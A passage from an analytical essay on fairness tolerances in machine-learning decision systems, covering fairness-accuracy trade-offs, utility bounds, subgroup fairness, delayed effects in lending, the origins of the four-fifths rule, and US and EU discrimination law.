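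Explicit numbers make mistakes easier to catch. In their credit example, Wu and colleagues give one kind of error less than a tenth of the weight of the other, then write a formula that keeps only the error with the smaller weight. Readers can spot the mistake because the weights are published. But applicants and defendants usually can't see the numbers that apply to them, and a tolerance of zero is just as explicit as one of 0.05. The argument is a good reason to publish whatever tolerance is in force, but it gives no particular reason to let the user change it.

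### Whether there is a trade-off to adjust

Much of the case for user control depends on the assumption that a smaller gap means lower accuracy. This has been proved for the most accurate classifier possible, when accuracy is measured against the outcomes the classifier is meant to predict. But in practice, the recorded outcomes may be wrong, and the model may not be the best one available.

Cooper and Abrams focus on the data used to measure accuracy, which researchers usually define as the share of predictions that match the recorded outcomes, or labels. US lenders refused loans to qualified Black applicants for decades, and data from such decisions can label people who would have repaid as likely defaulters. A model that correctly predicts they would repay gets a lower accuracy score. Cooper and Abrams conclude that the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is then a trade-off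 between fairness and past unfairness. They also observe that researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" but seldom about the cost of accuracy, which puts the burden of justification on people who favor fairness.

In the mortgage experiment, narrowing the gap reduced the model's accuracy by about 15 points for Black applicants and 2 points for others. But accuracy was measured against lenders' past decisions, so an approval counted as wrong if the lender had refused the application. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of who would have repaid.

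Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply the same reasoning to COMPAS data, with less certain results. When they forced a model to rate Black and other defendants as high-risk about equally often, its measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for the rest. Among Black defendants, wrong high-risk ratings fell from 63 to 2, while wrong low-risk ratings rose from 107 to 250. (These figures follow the article's discussion, which treats a low-risk rating as a "positive", but an earlier passage defines it the other way round.) They answer that accuracy was measured against records of new arrests, not new crimes. For example, Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate. They therefore reject the idea that society loses accuracy by making algorithms fairer.

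That claim goes further than the evidence. As they acknowledge, no reliable data show who actually commits crimes, so nobody can calculate the true loss from making the algorithm fairer, and there might be none. The marijuana figures suggest that many white offenders are missing from the records, which is a reason to rate more white defendants as risky, not to rate fewer Black defendants as risky. Their argument is stronger if courts care mainly about violence, because an arrest for possession is then poor evidence that a defendant is dangerous. At the least, the 31% is not a reliable measure of what is lost by making the algorithm fairer.

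A curve of accuracy against fairness can mislead a user who relies on it to pick a tolerance. If the records underrate a group, the curve exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by treating that group equally. The user is then likely to choose a looser tolerance in the cases where a tight one would do the most good.

The other line of criticism starts from the fact that developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but select different people. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) study the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. They find that searching this set deliberately turns up a much fairer model than picking one at random. Bell and colleagues cite similar results from four public-policy problems, in which researchers narrowed the gaps between groups in missed cases without making the models'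 selections less reliable.

These results have limits too. Dai and colleagues count any list of yes-or-no decisions as a model, so there are 2^N models for N people, and they note that ordinary training might never produce some of them. They also report findings by Laufer and colleagues that the search is computationally hard in general, and that a model that is fairer on the data at hand may not stay fairer on new people. "Equally accurate" means accurate to within the allowance, and Dai and colleagues prove that in large datasets the average model in the set loses nearly as much accuracy as the allowance permits. A trade-off therefore remains, but the first gains in fairness require little loss of accuracy, which is consistent with the argument about the last few points.

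This research suggests a different kind of control, in which the user sets the largest loss of accuracy they will accept and the software finds the smallest gap possible within that limit. In the hiring example, a firm willing to lose two percentage points of accuracy would get a gap of 0.1. The user would still choose a number, but a lender or an employer can estimate how much money a lost point of accuracy would cost.

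## What harm a small tolerance can hide

A fairness tolerance doesn't measure how much a decision matters to the people it affects. A gap of five percentage points in who receives a discount voucher does little harm, but the same gap in who gets a mortgage or bail can change many lives.

### Putting a value on each outcome

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, bring these stakes into the calculation. A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes, because the system selects or refuses a person who either would or would not succeed. Fadina and Schmidt assign each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and treat it as the same for everyone. In their main example, a college chooses among applicants who may or may not complete a degree. The amounts of money are illustrative:

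| | Would complete the degree | Would not complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | S = 170,000 | F = −60,000 (student debt) |
| Refused | M = 0 | R = 0 |

The utility gap is the standard group's average utility minus the protected group's. It works out as

utility gap = (S − F) × d₁ + (R − M) × d₂ + (F − M) × d₃

Here d₁ is the difference between the groups in the share of applicants who get in and complete the degree, d₂ is the difference in the share who are rejected and would not have completed it, and d₃ is the difference in selection rates.

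Fadina and Schmidt prove that if d₁ or d₂ differs even slightly from zero, some choice of utilities makes the utility gap as large as one likes. They also prove that the gap can't exceed 3εK if none of the three differences exceeds ε and none of the amounts in brackets exceeds K.

They conclude from the unlimited utility gap that a process can satisfy ε-fairness and still be "maximally unfair". The mathematics is right, but in the proof they choose the utilities after the difference between the groups is set. If the groups differ by one person in a thousand, a degree has to be worth a billion to produce a utility gap of a million. Real decisions have some ceiling, K, on what is at stake, and once K is fixed, halving ε halves the limit on the utility gap.

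The limit of 3εK is more useful in practice because it shows that the harm a tolerance can allow grows with the stakes of the decision. At ε = 0.05, the utility gap can reach 15 when the stakes are 100, and 34,500 when they are 230,000, as in the college example. A user who copies a tolerance of 0.05 from a low-stakes system to a high-stakes one accepts far more potential harm, although the setting looks the same.

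### A loose tolerance and the wrong measure

In the college example, both groups have a selection rate of 80%. Of those admitted, 90% complete the degree in the standard group and 70% in the protected group, which Fadina and Schmidt suggest may happen because the college has less data on the protected group and predicts its results less well. The share of all applicants who get in and graduate is then 72% in one group and 56% in the other, so d₁ is 0.16. The gap in average utility is

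0.16 × 230,000 = 36,800

This gap equals one term of the formula, because the other two are zero. If all three had been as large as possible, the gap would have been three times as big.

The example is striking, but it isn't evidence against loose tolerances. The selection rates are equal, so the college meets a demographic parity tolerance of zero, and the user has nothing left to tighten. The fault lies in the measure, which takes no account of what happens to students after admission. To compare this with the harm from a loose tolerance, suppose the college may admit 75% of the protected group instead of 80%:

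| | Selection rates | Completion rates of those admitted | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose tolerance only | 80% and 75% | 90% and 90% | 7,350 |
| Wrong measure only | 80% and 80% | 90% and 70% | 36,800 |
| Both | 80% and 75% | 90% and 70% | 41,850 |

If a college in the last row lowers its tolerance from 0.05 to zero, the gap of 41,850 shrinks by 5,050, or about an eighth. Even admitting every applicant from the protected group would leave a gap of 16,600. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college has to raise the protected group's completion rate, which no admissions setting can do.

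The college can't cite equal selection rates as evidence that the groups fare equally well, even if its admissions software isn't responsible for what happens in lectures. It knows which of its students graduate, so it could measure the difference directly. In Fadina and Schmidt's simplified model, where every refused applicant has the same utility, equal selection rates and equal success rates among those selected together guarantee a utility gap of zero, whatever the stakes.

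The utilities are rough because Fadina and Schmidt leave differences in wealth to later work. A debt of 60,000 does more damage to a poor family than to a rich one, so their figures probably understate the harm where the protected group is poorer.

### When a lower setting helps nobody

It is natural to assume that lowering the tolerance helps the worse-off group, even if the user or the better-off group loses something. In the hiring example with twenty applicants it did, but the software there could use a different cut-off for each group. If the firm must apply the same cut-off to everyone, the most accurate choice at each tolerance is quite different:

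| Tolerance | Shared cut-off | Hired from A and B | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 6 and 3 | 14.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 6 and 4 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 8 and 7 | 13.2 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 and 1 | 12.0 |

The easiest way to make the rates equal with one cut-off is to hire almost nobody, so when the tolerance drops from 0.1 to zero, the firm hires seven fewer people from A and six fewer from B, and makes worse decisions.

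Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that this can happen more generally. They study a support vector machine, a classifier that separates people with one straight boundary, and measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. They prove that, starting from any tolerance above zero that restricts the classifier, the user can lower the setting slightly and increase the classifier's training loss without changing anyone's decision. Lowering it further may take the favourable decision away from one person without giving it to anyone else.

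One arrangement Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Hu and Chen argue that a user who always prefers the lower tolerance will sometimes choose a dominated arrangement. On the Adult income dataset, each group's welfare rose and fell as they lowered the tolerance, and looser settings dominated some of the stricter ones.

How far this result applies to other systems depends on the method. Hu and Chen's tolerance applies to a stand-in for the gap in selection rates, introduced by Zafar and colleagues, which can differ a lot from the gap itself. The result also depends on using one boundary for everyone. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that with a separate cut-off for each group, giving more weight to narrowing the gap never lowers the disadvantaged group's selection rate. They add that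 the law may restrict separate cut-offs in fields such as lending. A lender that must use one rule for all applicants can't assume that a lower setting is better for the disadvantaged group, and should check how many applicants from each group it would approve at each setting.

### When one gap closes and another opens

A lower tolerance may widen a gap on another measure even when it helps the disadvantaged group. For example, the bank with perfect foresight approves the 60% of men and 48% of women who would repay, so its equal-opportunity gap is zero. To equalize the selection rates at 48%, it has to refuse 120 of every 600 men who would repay, which creates an equal-opportunity gap of 20 percentage points.

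Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured this effect on the Adult dataset, where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000. Their models also had to withstand small, deliberate changes to people's records. The researchers set a "fairness budget", a limit on the squared difference between men's and women's average scores. A budget of 0.015 therefore allows a difference of up to about 0.12. They tried five budgets with two kinds of model.

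| | Loosest budget | Tightest budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Simpler model** | | |
| Gap in selection rates | 15.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Equal-opportunity gap | men ahead by 9.8 | women ahead by 19.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.7% | 59.0% |
| **Neural network** | | |
| Gap in selection rates | 14.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Equal-opportunity gap | men ahead by 1.8 | women ahead by 22.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 73.1% | 67.0% |

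(These are averages on altered records. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to high and low earners, and guessing scores 50%.)

At the tightest budget, the simpler model selected men and women at almost equal rates but recognized high-earning women far more often than high-earning men. A user who looked only at selection rates would miss this difference. At the budget that brought the equal-opportunity gap closest to zero, the selection rates still differed by about nine points.

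Most of the narrowing also came from selecting fewer men. On unaltered records, a budget of 0.015 lowered the simpler model's selection rate by 8.4 percentage points for men and raised it by only about one point for women. This is mostly the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize.

The experiment covers one old dataset and three random splits, and the budget at which the equal-opportunity gap changed direction varied between runs. The mathematical point doesn't depend on the data, because Rivas and Frank prove that a system can have exact demographic parity and still have an equal-opportunity gap of any size, up to the maximum of 100 percentage points. If half of each group qualifies, a system could select all the qualified people in one group and all the unqualified people in the other. Both selection rates would be 50%, and the equal-opportunity gap would be 100 points.

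Demographic parity is not always the right measure to sacrifice. If the recorded outcomes are biased, an equal-opportunity gap calculated from them may be misleading. Users can't tell from a single tolerance when one measure is being traded for the other, so they need to see the group rates behind it.

### Small groups inside large ones

A gap between men and women compares averages, which can hide differences within each group. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a system that selects only Black men and white women, and all of them. The system selects half of each sex and half of each race, so it meets a tolerance of zero for both, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts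 to favour one party.

"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proposes checking a very large number of subgroups, defined by combinations of protected characteristics. No imperfect system can treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because the people it misjudges are themselves a subgroup. Checking even a restricted set can be computationally hard in the worst case, but the paper reports that standard learning methods worked well on real data with 18 protected characteristics.

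Their definition contains a tolerance of its own, which they write as γ:

subgroup's share of the population × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

The permitted gap therefore grows as the subgroup shrinks. At γ = 0.01, the limits are as follows:

| Subgroup's share of the population | Largest permitted gap from the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
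| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% | 100 points |

If the overall selection rate is 50%, a system can reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population and still comply. The tolerance gives no protection to a subgroup that makes up 1%.

Kearns and colleagues have a statistical reason for allowing larger disparities in smaller subgroups, since a strict limit would often penalise differences that arise by chance. In a population of 100,000, γ = 0.01 limits the shortfall in any subgroup to 1,000 favourable decisions, whether the subgroup has 50,000 members or 2,000. Ethically, this makes sense for someone who wants to limit the total number of people affected, but it is much harder to justify to a member of the smaller subgroup, who faces a far greater risk of being affected.

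How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes subgroup violations as pervasive and cites tests in which common fairness methods met their limits for single characteristics but not for combinations. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) applied several methods to US census data. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least one percentage point, either the gap between groups defined by race and sex together widened or accuracy fell for the worst-served of those groups.

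But rerunning an ordinary model with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, produced the same pattern in 55.0% of cases. Almost all of the excess over that rate came from one method, which sets separate cut-offs to equalize the groups' error rates. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-served subgroup. Tomar concludes that the method made results worse for everyone and did not concentrate the harm in one subgroup.

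The subgroups in these tests were small, typically about 160 people, so their measured results varied a lot by chance. A user who sees a subgroup do worse after changing the tolerance can't tell from one run whether the change caused it. For the same reason, an audit that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that a small subgroup is safe.

### After the decision

So far, selection has counted as a benefit unless a student drops out with debts. A loan can also harm a borrower who defaults, by lowering their credit score and making the next loan harder to get. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to examine how fairness limits affect a group's scores over time.

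In their model, an applicant's score rises if they repay a loan, falls if they default and stays the same if the lender refuses them. In one simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, while the lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 5 on each default. With these figures, the lender profits on average from applicants whose chance of repaying is above 83%, but a loan raises an applicant's score on average if that chance is above 67%. The lender therefore refuses an applicant with a 75% chance, even though a loan would raise their score by about 19 points on average. A loan to an applicant with a 60% chance would lower their score by 15 points on average.

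A fairness tolerance that lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off from 83% to 70% therefore raises that group's average score. If exact parity requires a cut-off of 50%, the extra loans to people below 67% reduce the gain, and enough of them can turn it into a loss. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the groups' scores. Equal opportunity can also make a lender approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness limit.

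They also show that a softer version of either requirement produces results between those of an unrestricted lender and those of exact parity, so the best setting for the disadvantaged group may lie somewhere in between. This is a real argument for a tolerance above zero, and unlike most such arguments, it is based on the interests of the people the limit is meant to protect. But it gives no reason to expect the lender to choose that setting, since the lender profits most with no limit.

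The model assumes that refusing a loan does no harm, so it leaves out part of the harm that a strict lender causes. Liu and colleagues note that if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, fairness limits help that group in a wider range of cases. So exact parity is less likely to be too generous when the data are biased in this way.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that applies the fairness requirement to long-term effects instead of today's decisions. The user still sets a tolerance, which is the highest acceptable probability that the method returns an unfair model. A one-time check can also go out of date when circumstances change. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of an economic change that alters who applies for loans, which can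 push a gap beyond its limit even if nobody changes the setting.

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether too little fairness can eventually harm the lender as well. They simulated 500,000 loan applicants using US credit-score data for Black and white borrowers, let the first round of decisions change people's scores, and then applied the same cut-offs again. They used a weight between 0 and 1 to set how much fairness counted relative to the lender's losses. When repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's score, any weight below about 0.19 could be replaced by a higher one that was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. At 0.19, the score that Black applicants needed fell from about 655 to 580. Some of the people who qualified under the lower cut-off repaid their loans and came back as safer customers.

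However, that result comes from a version of fairness that improves the worse-off group's position without limiting the gap between groups, which is what a tolerance limits. When the researchers gave weight to narrowing that gap, the software also raised the score that white applicants needed, from about 600 to as much as 700. The lender lost more on white applicants than it gained on Black applicants, and its losses were lowest with no weight on fairness. The simulation covers only one round of changes, but it suggests that a lender can't count on a tighter tolerance paying for itself.

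Another of their simulations shows why users shouldn't rely on accuracy to judge whether a setting is working. In an extreme case where scores can fall after a default but never rise, putting more weight on fairness led the system to lend to more Black applicants who then defaulted. Their scores dropped, so the system correctly refused more of them the next time, and its accuracy improved because these borrowers had become worse off.

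## Where tolerance values come from

Researchers nearly always pick round numbers for their tolerances, such as 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. This leaves unsolved the threshold problem that Regoli and colleagues raised, which is how small a gap has to be to count as fair enough.

Specialists in educational and employment testing ran into a similar problem in the decade after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They devised several statistical measures of fairness and found that they conflicted. Regoli and colleagues write that this movement had mostly disappeared by the late 1970s, probably in part because nobody agreed on what made discrimination unfair. The tolerance of 0.2 comes from a number from those years that is still in use.

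### A compromise between 70% and 90%

Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official explanation of the figure, only an anecdotal account. By that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff couldn't carry one out. One camp wanted a threshold of 70% and another wanted 90%, so they compromised on 80%.

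If an employer hired half of its male applicants, the 70% threshold one side wanted would have let it hire 35% of the women without further questions, while the 90% threshold the other side wanted would have required 45%. The difference is 100 jobs for every 1,000 women who apply.

In 1974 the federal office that oversees government contractors adopted the four-fifths rule as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Four years later, several federal agencies included it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination. The EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year at the time, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, wanted to prioritize the most serious cases. The agencies described the four-fifths rule as a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition".

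A threshold for sorting cases depends on how many cases an agency can handle as well as on how bad the gaps are. With more investigators, the EEOC could sensibly have used a 90% threshold, even if its view of what employers owed applicants had not changed.

A low ratio is also only the start of the legal inquiry. The employer can still defend its hiring test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the people suing can win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative, which is another test that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. A tolerance in software has the opposite role, because the software accepts any gap within the limit without further review.

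### Large gaps and reliable gaps

Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. One standard comes from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about the selection of grand jurors in Texas. It compares the number of people selected from a group with the number one would expect from the group's share of the pool. If n people are selected and the group makes up a share p of the pool, then

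expected number = n × p

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

The disparity is significant if the actual number differs from the expected number by more than "two or three" standard deviations. Chance alone produces a difference of at least two standard deviations about 5% of the time, and at least three about 0.3% of the time, so the court's phrase leaves it fairly unclear how strong the evidence must be.

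Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers to three employers:

| Applicants of each sex | Men and women hired | Ratio of selection rates | Women expected among those hired | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 and 3 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 50 and 30 | 0.60 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 and 4,500 | 0.90 | 4,750 | 5.1 |

The first employer falls far short of the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold, but a shortfall of one woman among eight hires could easily be due to chance. If every applicant had a 10% chance of getting a job, one sex's selection rate would still be below 80% of the other's about 69% of the time. The second employer also fails the rule, and whether its gap is statistically significant depends on whether the court sets the threshold at two standard deviations or three. The third employer passes easily, but chance is not a plausible explanation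 for its shortfall of 250 women.

Under the EEOC's guidance, a ratio above 80% may still indicate discrimination if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 80% may not if the numbers are small. Regoli and colleagues say that people often overlook these caveats. Watkins and Chen cite a federal court that refused to accept an employer's compliance with the four-fifths rule as a sufficient defence.

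Significance tests aren't a better basis for choosing a tolerance, however, because they measure how strong the evidence for a gap is, and that evidence can be strong even when the gap is tiny. If the third employer had hired 4,800 women instead of 4,500, the ratio would be 0.96, but the shortfall would still be about two standard deviations. A tolerance based on significance would therefore depend mostly on the employer's size, as an allowance for sampling error does. The usual 0.05 threshold in significance testing is the accepted risk of a false alarm, so it doesn't justify a tolerance of five percentage points.

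### From hiring guideline to software setting

The four-fifths rule entered computer science as a formula in 2015, when Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in a paper that Watkins and Chen later expanded, object that this definition strips out the legal context and creates new potential for harm. Under the original guideline, certain federal agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence of discrimination in employment. The formula omits the agencies and the restriction to employment, and makes a low ratio proof rather than evidence.

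The formula also compares the minority with the majority instead of with the most successful group. Suppose an employer selects 40% of applicants from the majority, 60% from a second group and 35% from a third. Under the guideline, the third group's rate is 58% of the highest rate, which is a clear warning. Under the formula, it is 87.5% of the majority's rate, which passes. If the dataset merges the second and third groups into a single "minority" and they are equally large, their combined rate is 47.5%, and the minority appears to be ahead of the majority.

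Watkins and colleagues also worry that users will mistake a passing ratio for legal clearance. They surveyed fairness toolkits, which are software packages that measure gaps between groups and often help to reduce them. In February 2022, four free ones gave the following guidance:

| Toolkit | Downloads | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 392,000 | None |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 179,000 | Ratio no more than 0.2 below 1, in a tutorial on medical spending |
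| Aequitas | 84,000 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, for several measures |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,000 | Ratio above 0.8, in any field |

Audit-AI's documentation called 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which contradicts the agencies' description. Aequitas applied its range to error rates as well as selection rates, so a model that wrongly flags 20% of innocent people in one group and 25% in another would pass. That difference might be defensible in some settings, but a hiring guideline doesn't justify it.

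Not suggesting a threshold, as in Fairlearn, seems the most responsible approach, but it has limits. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 80% from AI Fairness 360 instead. People who have to decide whether a model is acceptable will look for a number somewhere. A toolkit with no suggested threshold might do more good by prompting users to enter a reason along with the value they choose.

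The same threshold is also used in lending. Two of the main US fair-lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule in connection with disparate impact, but a commercial product for monitoring mortgages grouped ratios as below 80%, between 80% and 90%, or above 90%. H2O.ai, another software company, acknowledged in a paper that the threshold's relevance to other fairness measures was unclear.

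The objection is a persuasive warning about the law, but it doesn't show that 0.8 is a worse ethical threshold than 0.7 or 0.9. A shared convention at least makes systems easier to compare. But researchers depart even from the convention when they apply the number to a difference instead of a ratio, as Denis and colleagues do. The values 0.05 and 0.1 have even less justification, since they come from illustrations and research custom.

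### The US guidelines under revision

The legal basis of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025. He also removed two Democratic members of the EEOC, which left it unable to take formal votes for much of that year. A second Republican commissioner has since restored its quorum (*EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*, Today's General Counsel).

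The commission's current regulatory agenda includes rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, although the law firm Ogletree notes that an agenda states intentions and doesn't change the law. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The description fits the Uniform Guidelines. The commission has acted faster on narrower documents. It withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in July, and *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that it voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records.

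The agenda would also end employers' annual reports to the government on the make-up of their workforces. Another law firm, Seyfarth, calls these reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of such data. Without them, the EEOC would have more trouble spotting disparities, whatever threshold it used.

The Justice Department has gone further. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a June opinion by the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The office objects that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability for effects alone and press employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, the law forbids only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Under this reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful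 for a valid business purpose. Anyone suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and that a less problematic alternative would work equally well.

On this reading, a wide gap alone does not make a hiring system unlawful, and an employer could even face legal trouble for how it narrowed the gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. The court held that an employer may take such race-based action only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. As that liability narrows, fewer employers can produce such evidence. Software that meets a tolerance by giving each racial group its own cut-off may then be riskier for the employer than software that leaves the gap alone.

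The opinion doesn't bind courts, and rescinding the guidelines wouldn't repeal the Civil Rights Act, which itself prohibits hiring practices that cause an unjustified disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. Burrows thinks the right question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can't show that it does by citing a tolerance, even a low one.

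### European law without a number

EU non-discrimination law has no equivalent of the 80% threshold, and courts judge each case in its context. The law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that hires only people taller than 180 cm, which excludes far more women than men.

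The company can defend its rule by meeting a legal proportionality test. The company must prove that the rule serves a legitimate and sufficiently important aim, that no other means would achieve that aim, and that the rule does the least harm possible.

Under this test, a court reviewing a fairness tolerance would ask why the gap isn't smaller. If a lender's own software shows that it could reduce a gap from 0.10 to 0.05 with almost no loss of accuracy, the lender will struggle to justify 0.10. Another lender might justify 0.10 because any smaller gap would make its predictions useless. The acceptable value depends on the court's inquiry, so a developer can't look it up beforehand.

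A court can also consider which gap matters. Regoli and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the six largest departments together admitted 44% of the men who applied and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.68, well below four-fifths. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. The overall gap arose because more women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. These admissions would violate a limit on the overall gap, but if the limit applied to each department separately, most departments would not be found to disadvantage women. Regoli and colleagues point out that neither result settles whether the admissions were fair, because one can still ask why women applied to the more competitive departments.

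Legal scholars have tried to build this judgement into a fairness measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares people within categories of some factor that might justify a difference, such as education. Within each category, the disadvantaged group should make up the same share of the people accepted as of the people refused. Ideally, a court or an expert chooses the factor. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tested the measure with education as the factor for income, previous convictions for reoffending, and grades for law-school admission. They had no experts to consult and describe their choices as arbitrary. The choice of factor can matter more than the tolerance. If a group has less education because of earlier discrimination, comparing people with equal education leaves the resulting part of the gap out of the measure.

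Judging case by case suits the variety of decisions that algorithms make, but it gives developers little help before they release a system. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues note that few European cases deal with indirect discrimination. They also observe that people who never see a job advertisement don't know they have missed it, so many disputes will never reach a court. They want laws and policies to provide clear guidelines.

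A regulation could set the tolerance directly by naming an acceptable margin. Developers would then know what to aim for, and affected people would have a definite standard to invoke. But a single margin would repeat the main fault of the 80% threshold, because it would cover decisions with very different stakes and systems that could easily do better. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting separate margins for fields such as lending and hiring, each tied to a named fairness measure. It would then have to say which kind of fairness matters most in each field, which lawmakers have mostly avoided doing.

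### Which unfairness counts

In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue that regulators tolerate very little unfairness without explaining which kinds count. They imagine a court system choosing among three tools that predict whether a defendant would be dangerous if released before trial. The first is fairly accurate but more often overestimates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has the same error rate for every group but makes slightly more errors overall. The third matches the first's accuracy and the second's equal error rates, but it needs more sensitive personal data. None of the official frameworks they examined specifies which tool the court should choose. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires accuracy, privacy and protection against bias, but Bambauer and Zarsky find that it doesn't set minimum levels for these requirements or rank them.

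Bambauer and Zarsky's main American example is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. It criticized a lender for charging applicants more to refinance a student loan if they had attended a historically Black university. The evidence came from three fictional applicants who had identical finances but had attended different schools: Howard University, New Mexico State University and New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the accusation of racial bias would hold if Howard graduates paid the same as graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly white institution whose students have similar grades and prospects. They also ask how much accuracy the lender should give up, since less accurate predictions can raise interest rates for everyone. The Blueprint answers neither question, so a lender can't tell in advance what would meet its standard.

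Bambauer and Zarsky don't treat every disparity as a hard choice. One medical algorithm used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had often gone without treatment for financial and other reasons, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Correcting this error would probably not have made the algorithm less fair in any other respect, and Bambauer and Zarsky consider such flaws proper targets for regulation.

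For the harder cases, they propose that almost any conscientious and well-considered choice should count as "fair enough", unless the law has explicitly ranked the competing kinds of fairness. The system must also not be needlessly deficient in any of them, a requirement that is easy to accept and doesn't depend on a threshold. A bank with a gap of 0.10 would have to reduce it to 0.05 if it could do so without losing accuracy, privacy or anything else of value.

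Careful thought may not make the remaining choice fair. Suppose the bank could halve its gap by giving up one percentage point of accuracy but, after long deliberation, decides not to. The bank would have borne most of the lost accuracy, while the applicants bear the gap, so even a thorough decision can be one-sided. Bambauer and Zarsky fear that vague rules will turn into "check-the-box procedures" that let a company call almost anything fair. Their own standard has the same weakness, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a well-written memo reflects careful deliberation. They are right that it's unfair to punish a company for missing an unannounced standard. That is a reason for lawmakers to announce one, but it doesn't show that the bank's choice was fair to the applicants it turned away.

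## How the control can be misused

Users can misuse control over a tolerance in four ways: doing only what a known limit requires, choosing the measure or the tolerance after seeing the results, treating similar people differently in different places, or using the number to make a gap look approved. Most of the evidence is legal argument and experiments on public data. Two documented cases, involving an American lending platform and the British police, each show part of the problem.

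### Aiming just inside the limit

When lawmakers announce an acceptable gap, developers may aim only to stay within it. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, argue that a test made for judging past decisions changes its function when developers use it to build models. In court, a gap only starts the inquiry, but developers who keep a model's gap below the limit may never have to justify the model.

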